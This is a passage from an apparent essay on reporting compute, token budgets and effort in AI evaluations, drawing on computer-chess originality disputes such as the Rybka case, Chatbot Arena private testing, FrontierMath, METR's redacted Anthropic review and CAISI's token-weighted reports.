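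AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether a model's performance has stopped improving as the budget rises. The check requires at least some runs above the budget the tester hopes to settle on. It also has to be repeated for new models, because a budget that was large enough for Opus 4 on FrontierMath was too small for some of its successors.

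## Who checks results and settles disputes

A hardware limit or a token budget is useful only if someone can check that entrants kept to it. Chess organisers often couldn't check this, because an entrant's machine might be in another country and connected over the internet. The longest dispute the ICGA had to settle, however, was about the code in Rybka, the engine that had dominated its championships both with and without hardware limits.

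The ICGA's Rule 2 said each program must be its entrants' original work, and that they must name the authors of any game-playing code they had borrowed. Van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, in *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, describe how the ICGA had enforced it before. It banned the engine List from the 2003 championship because its author refused to let anyone inspect the code. In 2006 it removed Lion++ after four rounds, when two experts had separately concluded that it wasn't original. (David Levy, the ICGA's president, co-wrote the article, which gives the ICGA's side of the Rybka case.)

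### The complaint against Rybka

In 2005 Fabien Letouzey's engine Fruit came second in the world championship. He published its code under the GPL, a licence that lets people reuse code if they share their own versions on the same terms. About six months after Fruit 2.1, Vasik Rajlich released Rybka 1.0 beta, which was stronger than Fruit. He didn't publish its code.

Suspicion grew in 2007, when an engine called Strelka gave the same analysis as Rybka in many positions. Strelka's author said he had based it on Fruit, while Rajlich said it was obviously a clone of Rybka. If both were right, Rybka had a lot in common with Fruit. Letouzey looked at Strelka's code and found that its author had typed it all himself but had rewritten Fruit's algorithms, much as a translator rewrites a book. Letouzey says he learned of the connection with Rybka only in January 2011, when he published an open letter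 asking what had happened.

On 1 March 2011, Letouzey and 13 other programmers, including Mark Uniacke of Hiarcs, Richard Pijl and Tord Romstad, made a formal complaint to the ICGA. They alleged that Rybka was an advanced derivative of Fruit 2.1 and that this had made the competitions "grossly unfair". They also asked the ICGA to keep a copy of every program that played in its events for later examination.

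### The panel and its evidence

The ICGA appointed Robert Hyatt, Mark Lefler (who wrote the engine Now) and Harvey Williamson (of the Hiarcs team) to run the investigation. A panel of 34 programmers and other experts could read the evidence and vote. Nobody on the panel had Rybka's source code, so the investigators reverse-engineered the versions Rajlich had released, which contained only machine instructions.

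Most of the evidence concerned the evaluation function, the part of an engine that scores a position. The investigators reported that Rybka 1.0 beta and Fruit used identical formulas for the value of a pawn, knight, bishop, rook or queen on each square. They also found that the two programs counted a piece's available moves and judged the king's safety in the same way. By their measure, Rybka's evaluation was 7.5 standard deviations away from other programs' but nearly identical to Fruit's. That figure is less exact than it looks, because someone had to judge how similar two features were.

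The panel did not claim that Rajlich had pasted in Fruit's code. The two engines store the board differently, so the code would have needed rewriting. Levy argued in ChessBase's *ICGA/Rybka controversy* (2012) that a program converted this way is still a derivative, and that Rajlich's offence was failing to declare it.

The evidence about Hyatt's engine Crafty was more direct. A version of Rybka from before its first public release contained what looked like hundreds of lines of Crafty's code, including obsolete parts and tests that remained in Crafty by accident. Two programmers might independently choose the same formula for a rook, but they would be unlikely to leave the same useless code in their programs. However, the case about the championships rested on the evidence about Fruit.

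The investigators also pointed to Rybka's rating, which rose from about 2064 to 2919 in little more than a year. This is weaker evidence, because the ratings probably came from different pools of opponents and because a programmer can learn a lot from published code without copying it. Rajlich had said in 2005 that he went through Fruit's code "forwards and backwards and took many things", which could mean either copying code or learning from it.

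### The ban and the new champions

All sixteen panel members who voted thought Rybka had broken Rule 2, and the ICGA's executive agreed by five votes to none. In *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships*, Levy (2011) announced on 28 June that the ICGA had disqualified Rajlich from the 2006 to 2010 championships, banned him for life, and demanded that he return his trophies and prize money.

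| Year | New champion |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Zappa |
| 2008 | Hiarcs |
| 2009 | Junior, Shredder and Deep Sjeng |
| 2010 | Rondo and Thinker |

The ICGA moved everyone else up one place but didn't change their scores, which still included points taken from Rybka. This affected the 2009 title. Game AI Forum's *17th World Computer Chess Championship* lists the three new champions with 6.5 points each, but Shredder's total includes half a point from a draw with Rybka, while Junior and Deep Sjeng lost to it. If the ICGA had removed Rybka's games from the scores, Junior and Deep Sjeng would have shared the title, half a point ahead of Shredder.

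Rajlich denied the charge. In an email to Levy in May 2011, he wrote that Rybka did not include other people's game-playing code, apart from standard exceptions, and that he did not think "derived from" applied either. He offered no detailed defence, although Levy had contacted him about the case six times between February and June and the ICGA had asked him to join the panel.

### Criticism of the process

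Søren Riis, a computer scientist in London and a moderator of the Rybka forum, defended Rajlich in four articles for ChessBase. He listed ten substantive differences between the two evaluation functions. He also argued that the supposed Rybka code in the ICGA's side-by-side comparisons was a reconstruction made to resemble Fruit. He said that one piece of evidence, about Rybka's time management, was just a single mistyped character that had no effect on its play. He added that most chess programmers of the period had learned from Fruit, but that the ICGA had investigated only Rybka. Mark Watkins, who had compiled much of the evidence, published a long technical reply.

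Riis's objection to the reconstructed code is a fair warning, because side-by-side listings can make two programs look more alike than they are. But it doesn't explain the number of matching features or the leftovers from Crafty. There is strong evidence that Rybka owed more to Fruit than Rajlich had declared.

The conduct of the investigation is harder to defend. Hyatt had written one of the two programs that Rajlich was accused of copying, and Williamson's team received the 2008 title. Ken Thompson agreed to be named, but the other voters stayed anonymous, so outsiders could not tell how many of them were Rybka's rivals. Levy replied that few people are expert enough to judge such a case and that most of them write competing engines. That is a good reason to hear evidence from rivals, but it hardly justifies letting them run the inquiry.

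Levy's accounts also differ on the order of events. He told ChessBase that the panel voted before the three organisers wrote their report, but in the later article he said it voted afterwards. The ICGA had found Fruit's influence in Rybka versions up to 2.3.2a, from June 2007, but hadn't closely analysed the later ones. It cancelled the 2008 to 2010 titles on the grounds that Rajlich would already have been banned if anyone had discovered the earlier offence in time.

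### The FIDE ruling

Rajlich and Chris Whittington, another programmer, complained to the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation. The commission decided the case in 2014 and delivered its ruling in 2015. The parties could quote from the judgment but not publish it in full. *The Rybka* (Chess for All Ages, 2015) reproduces a passage in which the commission unanimously ruled that the ICGA broke FIDE's code of ethics by imposing a lifetime ban "in absence of a clear statutory basis and without sufficient procedural guarantees". The commission gave the ICGA a warning and invited it to change its statutes.

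The ICGA had a list of possible penalties, including bans of any length, but the list was in the charter of the investigation panel, which the ICGA set up after the last of the five championships. Some ICGA officers wanted a ten-year ban, but a majority chose a lifetime ban.

The quoted passage concerns the ban and the procedure. It neither confirms nor overturns the ICGA's finding that Rybka was derived from Fruit. An unfair procedure can produce a correct conclusion about code, so a reader can accept both the panel's technical evidence and FIDE's criticism.

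By 2013 the ICGA had rewritten Rule 2 to let entrants use other people's code if they had a legal right to it and declared it. The tournament director could demand a working copy of the program and test it for similarity, and programmers had to keep their source code for a year. These changes would have made the Rybka investigation much easier.

### Originality in neural networks

Neural networks made originality harder to define, because an engine can combine one person's search with another's network. TCEC faced this problem with two engines related to Leela. Deus X ran its own network in Leela's engine, and AllieStein joined a new search program, Allie, to a separately trained network, Stein. Alexander Lyashuk, a Leela developer, published diagrams showing which components each engine shared with Leela, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page.

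TCEC's organisers settled on a rule that at least two of three components had to be original: the code that trains the network, the network itself, and the engine that runs it. AllieStein qualified with its own engine and network, but a new network trained with Leela's code and run in Leela's engine would not have qualified. Someone still has to decide how much a programmer must change before a component counts as new.

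### ShashChess and Leela's withdrawal

The ICGA met the same problem at its last world championship, in 2024, when it admitted ShashChess, a derivative of Stockfish. Stockfish's developers had decided not to enter. Leela Chess Zero's *Why we withdrew from WCCC* (2024) calls ShashChess a clone and gives three reasons. First, its changes to Stockfish were minor, and the main ones came from another derivative. Second, its new features were optional, so its operator could switch them off and play with what was essentially Stockfish. Third, a similarity test found its evaluation virtually indistinguishable from Stockfish's, closer than those of two successive minor Stockfish releases are to each other.

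ShashChess's author replied on the forum that the program was a derivative, not a clone, that he had declared this, and that he had the Stockfish team's permission. A Stockfish contributor denied that the team had given permission. In an answer that Graham Banks copied into TalkChess' *WCCC 2024 participants are announced* (2024), the organiser said the case had taken two months of discussion and that the Stockfish team was "apathetic" about it. He had decided that the championship would be better with a Stockfish variant than without one.

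The ICGA's decision to let ShashChess play was probably within the 2013 wording of Rule 2, since the GPL gives anyone a right to use Stockfish's code and the ICGA knew where ShashChess came from. But Leela's team had a good complaint about the checking. The team says the ICGA relied on the ShashChess author's description and forwarded his answers without an independent test. Leela withdrew, and ShashChess stayed in. Stoofvlees, Jonny and Raptor shared the title, according to *Sin Dolor No Hay Gloria* (Pascutto, 2025).

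### What each remedy could check

Game organisers have tried several ways of settling disputes, and each gave them different information.

| Remedy | What it could establish | What it left unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Polling entrants, as after the eight-core dispute | Which rule past entrants preferred | Whether a different rule would attract new ones |
| Splitting the title | How engines do under each hardware rule | How much the open champion owes to its machine |
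| Running engines on the organiser's machine | The hardware and time used in the game | Who wrote the code, and how much computing went into preparing it |
| An expert panel | Whether a program resembles another | What is in versions the panel doesn't examine |
| Withdrawal | That an entrant objects strongly | Whether the objection is right |

Of the remedies here, only having the organiser run the engines checks compute directly. It also gives the organiser a copy of the program, which helps if someone later questions its originality. The Rybka case had no appeal within the ICGA, and FIDE's ruling came about four years after the ban, so it could not help Rajlich compete in the meantime.

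### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings much like Elo ratings. In April 2025, Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies had an unfair advantage because they could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they liked. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

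Some of the advantage is luck, as when a tester keeps the best of 20 equally good prompts. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

The operators replied that their policy on private testing was public and that they list a score only for the model a company releases. They said new votes then correct a score that began too high by luck. They also argued that some models really are better, and compared the complaint to calling it unfair that the best shooter in basketball has a higher average than other players.

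New votes remove the luck, but not the advantage of having had 27 chances to find out what voters like. A company could use those chances to choose a chattier model that is no better at solving problems. The Llama 4 case also showed that the operators' rule needed enforcing. Meta reached second place with a special conversational version, while the version it released to the public ranked around 32nd. The operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they updated the policy.

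### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI made the FrontierMath problems with money from OpenAI, which it disclosed only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on the benchmark. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known this. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and planned to withhold the solutions to 50 of them as a check.

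A held-back set can reveal whether a model does suspiciously well on problems its developer has seen, but not how much compute the developer used. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more inference compute or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The gap between the two companies' results therefore isn't evidence of cheating, but outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right.

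### METR's redacted assessment

An evaluator with access inside the company can see much more. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal records and interviews with staff so it could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

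The public evidence alone supports a much vaguer conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's analysis of a combined benchmark score, which rose at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Readers can't check that, because Anthropic considers its compute information too commercially sensitive to publish (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

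METR's access still revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that outsiders could not have found. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

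A committee of the British parliament then asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day in a reply with the same title. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

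Byrne's distinction is sensible. A second group of experts could check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the details. In the Rybka case, the ICGA published its evidence and hid the names of most voters, so critics such as Riis could at least argue about the code. Here, nobody outside Anthropic and METR can examine the evidence.

### What a tester can't see through an interface

Most testers have far less access than METR. They send a prompt to a developer's server and get back an answer, a bill and perhaps a token count. Suppose a model solves each task in a set 30% of the time. If the developer's server secretly makes four attempts and can recognise a correct one, it will return a correct answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.7^4). The tester would then report, in good faith, that the model scores 76% on a single attempt.

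The server may also choose between models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT sent some questions to a fast model and others to one that reasoned for longer. This automatic switching failed on the first day, and the company's chief executive said the failure had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Results from tests run through ChatGPT that day would have reflected the fault as well as the models' abilities.

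Even an accurate token count doesn't show how much compute a model used, because developers seldom publish how many parameters it uses per token. They also often hide the full reasoning, so the tester has to trust their count. Response time gives a rough clue, but running attempts in parallel uses more compute while adding little to the time. Chess players had a similar worry about the engine Rybka, and Letouzey asked in an open letter whether it disguised the search depth it displayed.

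This matters when a tester wants to compare two models at equal compute or predict what a model could do with more compute. It matters little to a customer who gets the same service at the same price, because the score correctly describes the product.

Cryptography may eventually help verify which model produced a result. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it, which would expose a server that secretly switched models. However, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this adds 70 to 95 times the normal computation. If the price rose in proportion, a $168 run of AISI's Zero Energy test would cost at least about $12,000.

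Spot checks would take less computation. If a provider substituted another model for 10% of its responses, proofs for 30 randomly chosen responses would have a 96% chance of catching it, provided it had to commit to its responses before learning which ones the tester would pick. For a test with 1,000 responses, the 30 proofs would add roughly two to three times the original computation.

Even if a provider proved that a certain model wrote an answer, a tester couldn't tell whether the provider had generated 20 answers and thrown 19 away. To check, the tester would need the server's complete records or a copy of the model to run on their own machines, which only open-weight models and a few special agreements allow.

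## What an evaluation report should state about compute and effort

Testers can record the settings, limits, number of attempts and cost of their own test, even though they can't see everything a provider's server does. Most published results leave out some of this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) checked about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. None of the results for agents included the limits on the run. When a developer and an outsider had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers reported none.

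The original reports may be somewhat better than this, because Reuel and colleagues used automatic tools to collect many results from leaderboards, and such tools can lose settings. But many readers also get their results from leaderboards. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the model QwQ-32B scored 76.4 on one public list and 12.0 on another. Nobody could tell from the scores alone what the testers had done differently.

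### Existing proposals

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI recommend that evaluators report performance as a function of compute, describe the test procedure explicitly, and compare old and new models with the same procedure over the same range of budgets. Brown also asks for curves of performance against compute. He proposes updating both benchmarks and the frameworks developers use to judge dangerous abilities, so that they account for the large amounts of compute people can realistically use.

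Reuel and colleagues drew up a much longer list from 52 papers and then interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Its items on resources ask for:

- the compute and number of samples needed to run the evaluation
- the cost in tokens, dollars and time, and what those figures leave out
- the trade-offs between cheaper and more thorough ways of running it
- any difference between the planned resources and those the testers actually used.

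Other items cover the prompts and scaffold, and any difference between the tested model and the one on sale. But the automatic check that produced the 96.5% doesn't cover cost, so a result could pass with no cost reported.

All these proposals treat the test procedure as part of the result. They differ mainly in how many budgets to test. AISI and Brown want a range, while an Evaluation Card can describe a test at a single budget. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sets one token budget for each of its agent benchmarks.

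### How CAISI reports ability, tokens and cost

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, that gives its ability, token budgets and cost together. CAISI ran all the agents in the same simple scaffold. The budget was one million "weighted" tokens on two of its own benchmarks and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

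weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 500,000 different ones, but rereads its history so often that its total input reaches ten million. Its total under CAISI's weighting is 100,000 + 115,000 + 200,000, or 415,000 tokens, while AISI would count 10.1 million for the same run. An agent working this way could use about 24 million unweighted tokens before reaching CAISI's limit of one million. A token budget therefore means little unless the report explains how the tester counted tokens.

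CAISI estimates ability with what is effectively the chess rating formula, treating each task as an opponent whose rating is its difficulty. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749 and GPT-5.5 1260, and CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the leading US models. That estimate applies at CAISI's budgets. The gap between US and Chinese models might be wider at larger budgets, because Claude Opus 5.5 gained more from extra money than Kimi K3.1 Pro did on the FrontierML research tasks.

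CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability and price, on the tasks that both solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. This method ignores failed attempts, so it understates the cost of a model whose failed attempts are expensive.

CAISI also published the token prices it had used. By 5 June, according to *DeepSeek Made AI Cheap. Now It Needs Billions to Keep It Cheap*, DeepSeek was charging exactly a quarter of each price. If the token counts and GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed the same, DeepSeek's model would then have been 65% to 88% cheaper on all seven benchmarks. Readers could calculate this only because CAISI had published the old prices.

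Smaller choices matter too. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by GLM-5.2's developer that asks for an explanation, an answer and a level of confidence. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading US models without their system-level safeguards, as CAISI and AISI did in a joint test of Kimi K3. Those scores are useful for judging danger, but the public can't use the models in that form.

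CAISI's design does not check whether the token budget was large enough. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token budget. A second score at a larger budget would show how much of the difference comes from the budget.

### A bare score and a full report

Suppose a developer announces that its new model, the fictional Heron 2, solved 60% of 200 hacking tasks, and that Heron 1 solved 45% a year earlier. A reader might conclude that the developer's models improved a lot in a year, and that Heron 2 will succeed at a similar task 60% of the time. The table lists what a full report would add.

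| Field | Why it matters | Entry for Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Versions with similar names can score differently | Version of 1 October, "high" reasoning, safeguards off |
| Benchmark and marking | Tasks and markers change | Version 2, marked by a program |
| Scaffold and tools | They affect what the model can do | Developer's own scaffold, command line, no internet |
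| Tokens | A low cap cuts off long tasks | Cap of 20 million per attempt, counting everything read and written; average use 8 million |
| Attempts and choice of answer | More attempts give more chances to succeed | Four per task, solved if any succeeds; a single attempt solves 39% |
| Feedback | The model can use it to correct mistakes | The model learns when an attack has worked |
| Cost | Prices change quickly | $6 per attempt at 1 October prices |
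| Time | Users may have a deadline | Median of 50 minutes per attempt |
| Staff effort | Poor prompts or tools can hide an ability | 40 hours, of which the last 20 added 3 points |
| Slope at the cap | A rising score is only a lower bound | 56% at 10 million tokens and 60% at 20 million, or 13 points per tenfold increase |
| Projection | Readers can check it later | 69% at 100 million tokens, with a range of 63% to 76% |

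A customer can now see that one attempt succeeds 39% of the time, and that the 60% figure came from four attempts and a program that could recognise a success. Four attempts cost $24, so the developer paid $40 per solved task ($24 divided by 0.60). A customer who makes one attempt per task would pay about $15 per solved task ($6 divided by 0.39). The customer would also get the version with safeguards on, which might refuse some of the tasks.

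Suppose Heron 1 also had four attempts, but in a simpler scaffold and with only two million tokens per attempt. When the developer reruns it in Heron 2's scaffold with 20 million tokens per attempt, it solves 57% of the tasks, three points below Heron 2. With 200 tasks, a gap that small could easily be luck, so the evidence of progress nearly disappears.

A reader assessing danger should be more worried after reading the full report. Heron 2's score was still rising when it ran out of tokens, and the last 20 hours of staff work had also raised it, so 60% is a lower bound. The projection's range allows for luck in the eight tasks that Heron 2 solved only with the second ten million tokens, but it assumes that the trend continues, which nobody has tested. Heron 1, which has been on sale for a year, is also almost as good at hacking as Heron 2.

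### Different budgets for different readers

Buyers mainly need the cost, the time and a score for settings they can get, at a budget close to what they would spend. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, publishes the cost per task alongside an overall index of ability. In July, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index at $0.32 a task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04. GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher but cost eight times as much per task. Whether the extra points are worth the price depends on how serious a mistake would be for the buyer.

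An evaluation report should state cost and time together because buyers can often trade one for the other. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A faster mode costs twice as much and generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. In that mode, a $10 job that takes an hour could cost $20 and take as little as 24 minutes, if nearly all of that hour is spent generating text.

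Tracking progress depends most on keeping the benchmark, scaffold, feedback and budget the same from year to year. Even revising the tasks can distort a trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the time horizons of seven models on the old and new versions of METR's task set. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, though with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. Anyone who joined the two series without a correction would see progress speed up partly because METR had changed the tasks.

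Costa also thinks a forecast should state the exact model, scaffold, tools, judge and budget behind its data, and include a plan, fixed in advance, for checking the forecasting method against past results. This standard is sensible for the projection field because almost any curve can fit three or four points.

Readers judging how dangerous a model is need to know the result at the highest budget and effort a realistic attacker could manage. They also need to know how much more compute would improve the result at that level, what the run cost, and whether the safeguards were on.

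No single budget suits all these readers. For Heron 2, a buyer might want one attempt with two million tokens, and a government agency might want many attempts with 100 million. Someone tracking progress would choose the budget earlier models had, even if it is now rather low.

### Fixed-budget and open-budget classes

Evaluators could divide results into two labelled classes, fixed-budget and open-budget, much like the two world titles in computer chess. MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for AI hardware, also has two divisions. In the closed division, all entrants must run an equivalent model, so the results mainly compare machines and the software that drives them. In the open division, entrants may change the model. In a fixed-budget class, AI evaluators would instead keep compute the same to compare models.

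In the fixed-budget class, the evaluator would announce the scaffold, token cap, number of attempts and feedback in advance and apply them to every model. In the open-budget class, developers could use anything they liked but would have to publish what they used. CAISI's scores would belong in the first class and OpenAI's mathematics results in the second. Entrants in the open chess championship disclosed their hardware, but many AI developers now do not.

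The labels would stop readers from putting a $5 result and a $5,000 result in the same ranking. They would also make it obvious when a developer had entered only the open class. The report would still need the other fields, because the label "fixed" doesn't show whether the budget was high or low.

Any fixed budget will also become too small as models gain the ability to use more compute, so the evaluator should review the cap every year. When it raises the cap, it can test several models at both the old and new budgets so that readers can relate the two sets of scores, an approach suggested by the SSDF's practice with new computers.

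### What developers report now

Developers' recent reports contain some of these fields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 gives results at different reasoning-effort levels. According to Digital Applied (2026), Fable 5's score on the coding test FrontierCode Diamond rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at the maximum, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% at every level. Such results are close to a capability curve, but "high" on one model may use far more tokens than "high" on another, so each level needs a token count or a cost.

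Effort settings are also easy to misreport. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had performed best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business test, from "max" to "high". A customer who followed the first version might have paid for reasoning that didn't help. For the later Fable 5.1, the unofficial guide claudefa.st lists a default of high effort in Anthropic's programming interface and medium in its Cowork app, so a tester who reports only "default settings" hasn't specified the effort level. Users also can't set a token budget for Fable 5.1's reasoning the way AISI did for the models in its study.

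OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports the time per task for one test of computer use, OSWorld 2.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The newer model was both more accurate and faster, although the times come from simulations. The announcement also says that tasks on another test finish 1.9 times as fast with the new model and an updated scaffold, but it doesn't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's in that figure.

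The announcement's opening paragraph gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC puzzles, without stating the budget. Knowing the budget would hardly change anyone's view of the model's ability on these puzzles, since the score is already close to the maximum, but it would matter to a customer, who might be able to get the same answers for less from another model.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, but an agent that writes less could still use more tokens in total if it reads much more. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a change log, separates the tests behind its danger ratings from "additional informational assessments". The separation is useful because the tests behind a danger rating are the ones that most need a large budget.

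### Secrecy, expense and unannounced changes

Publishing prices and token counts for a model already on sale reveals little that is secret, because customers can see both on their own bills. The case for keeping the scaffold secret is stronger, especially in hacking tests, where publishing it could help an attacker. The developer could withhold the scaffold's code and still publish the tokens, attempts, cost and staff hours. If a model isn't on sale and has no price, the report can give tokens and time instead of cost.

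Reuel and colleagues also mention publishing a hash of a private document, a short code calculated from the document's contents. An auditor who later sees the document can use the hash to check whether it has changed since the hash was published, but not whether it was complete or truthful.

Most of the fields take little work to fill in, because the software that runs an evaluation can record the settings, tokens and time automatically. Reuel and colleagues fill in much of their cards from existing records because evaluators have rarely adopted forms that they had to complete by hand. Someone still has to write down the staff hours. Rerunning older models and testing at larger budgets are expensive, and a small team that can't afford them should write "not tested" so that readers don't assume its score has plateaued.

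The hardest problem is that a provider can change a model without changing its name. The report should therefore give the test dates, and the tester can repeat some tasks at the end to check for changes, though this will catch only large ones. If a model solves about half of 100 tasks, luck alone can typically make two runs differ by up to seven percentage points.

CAISI avoided the problem for GLM-5.2 by downloading the model and running it on its own servers. It chose a compressed version, which stores numbers less precisely, over the original because Z.ai, the developer, seems to use the compressed one for its own customers. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks, but it warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results. For closed models, developers would need to give each version a permanent name and keep it available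 long enough for others to repeat the tests.
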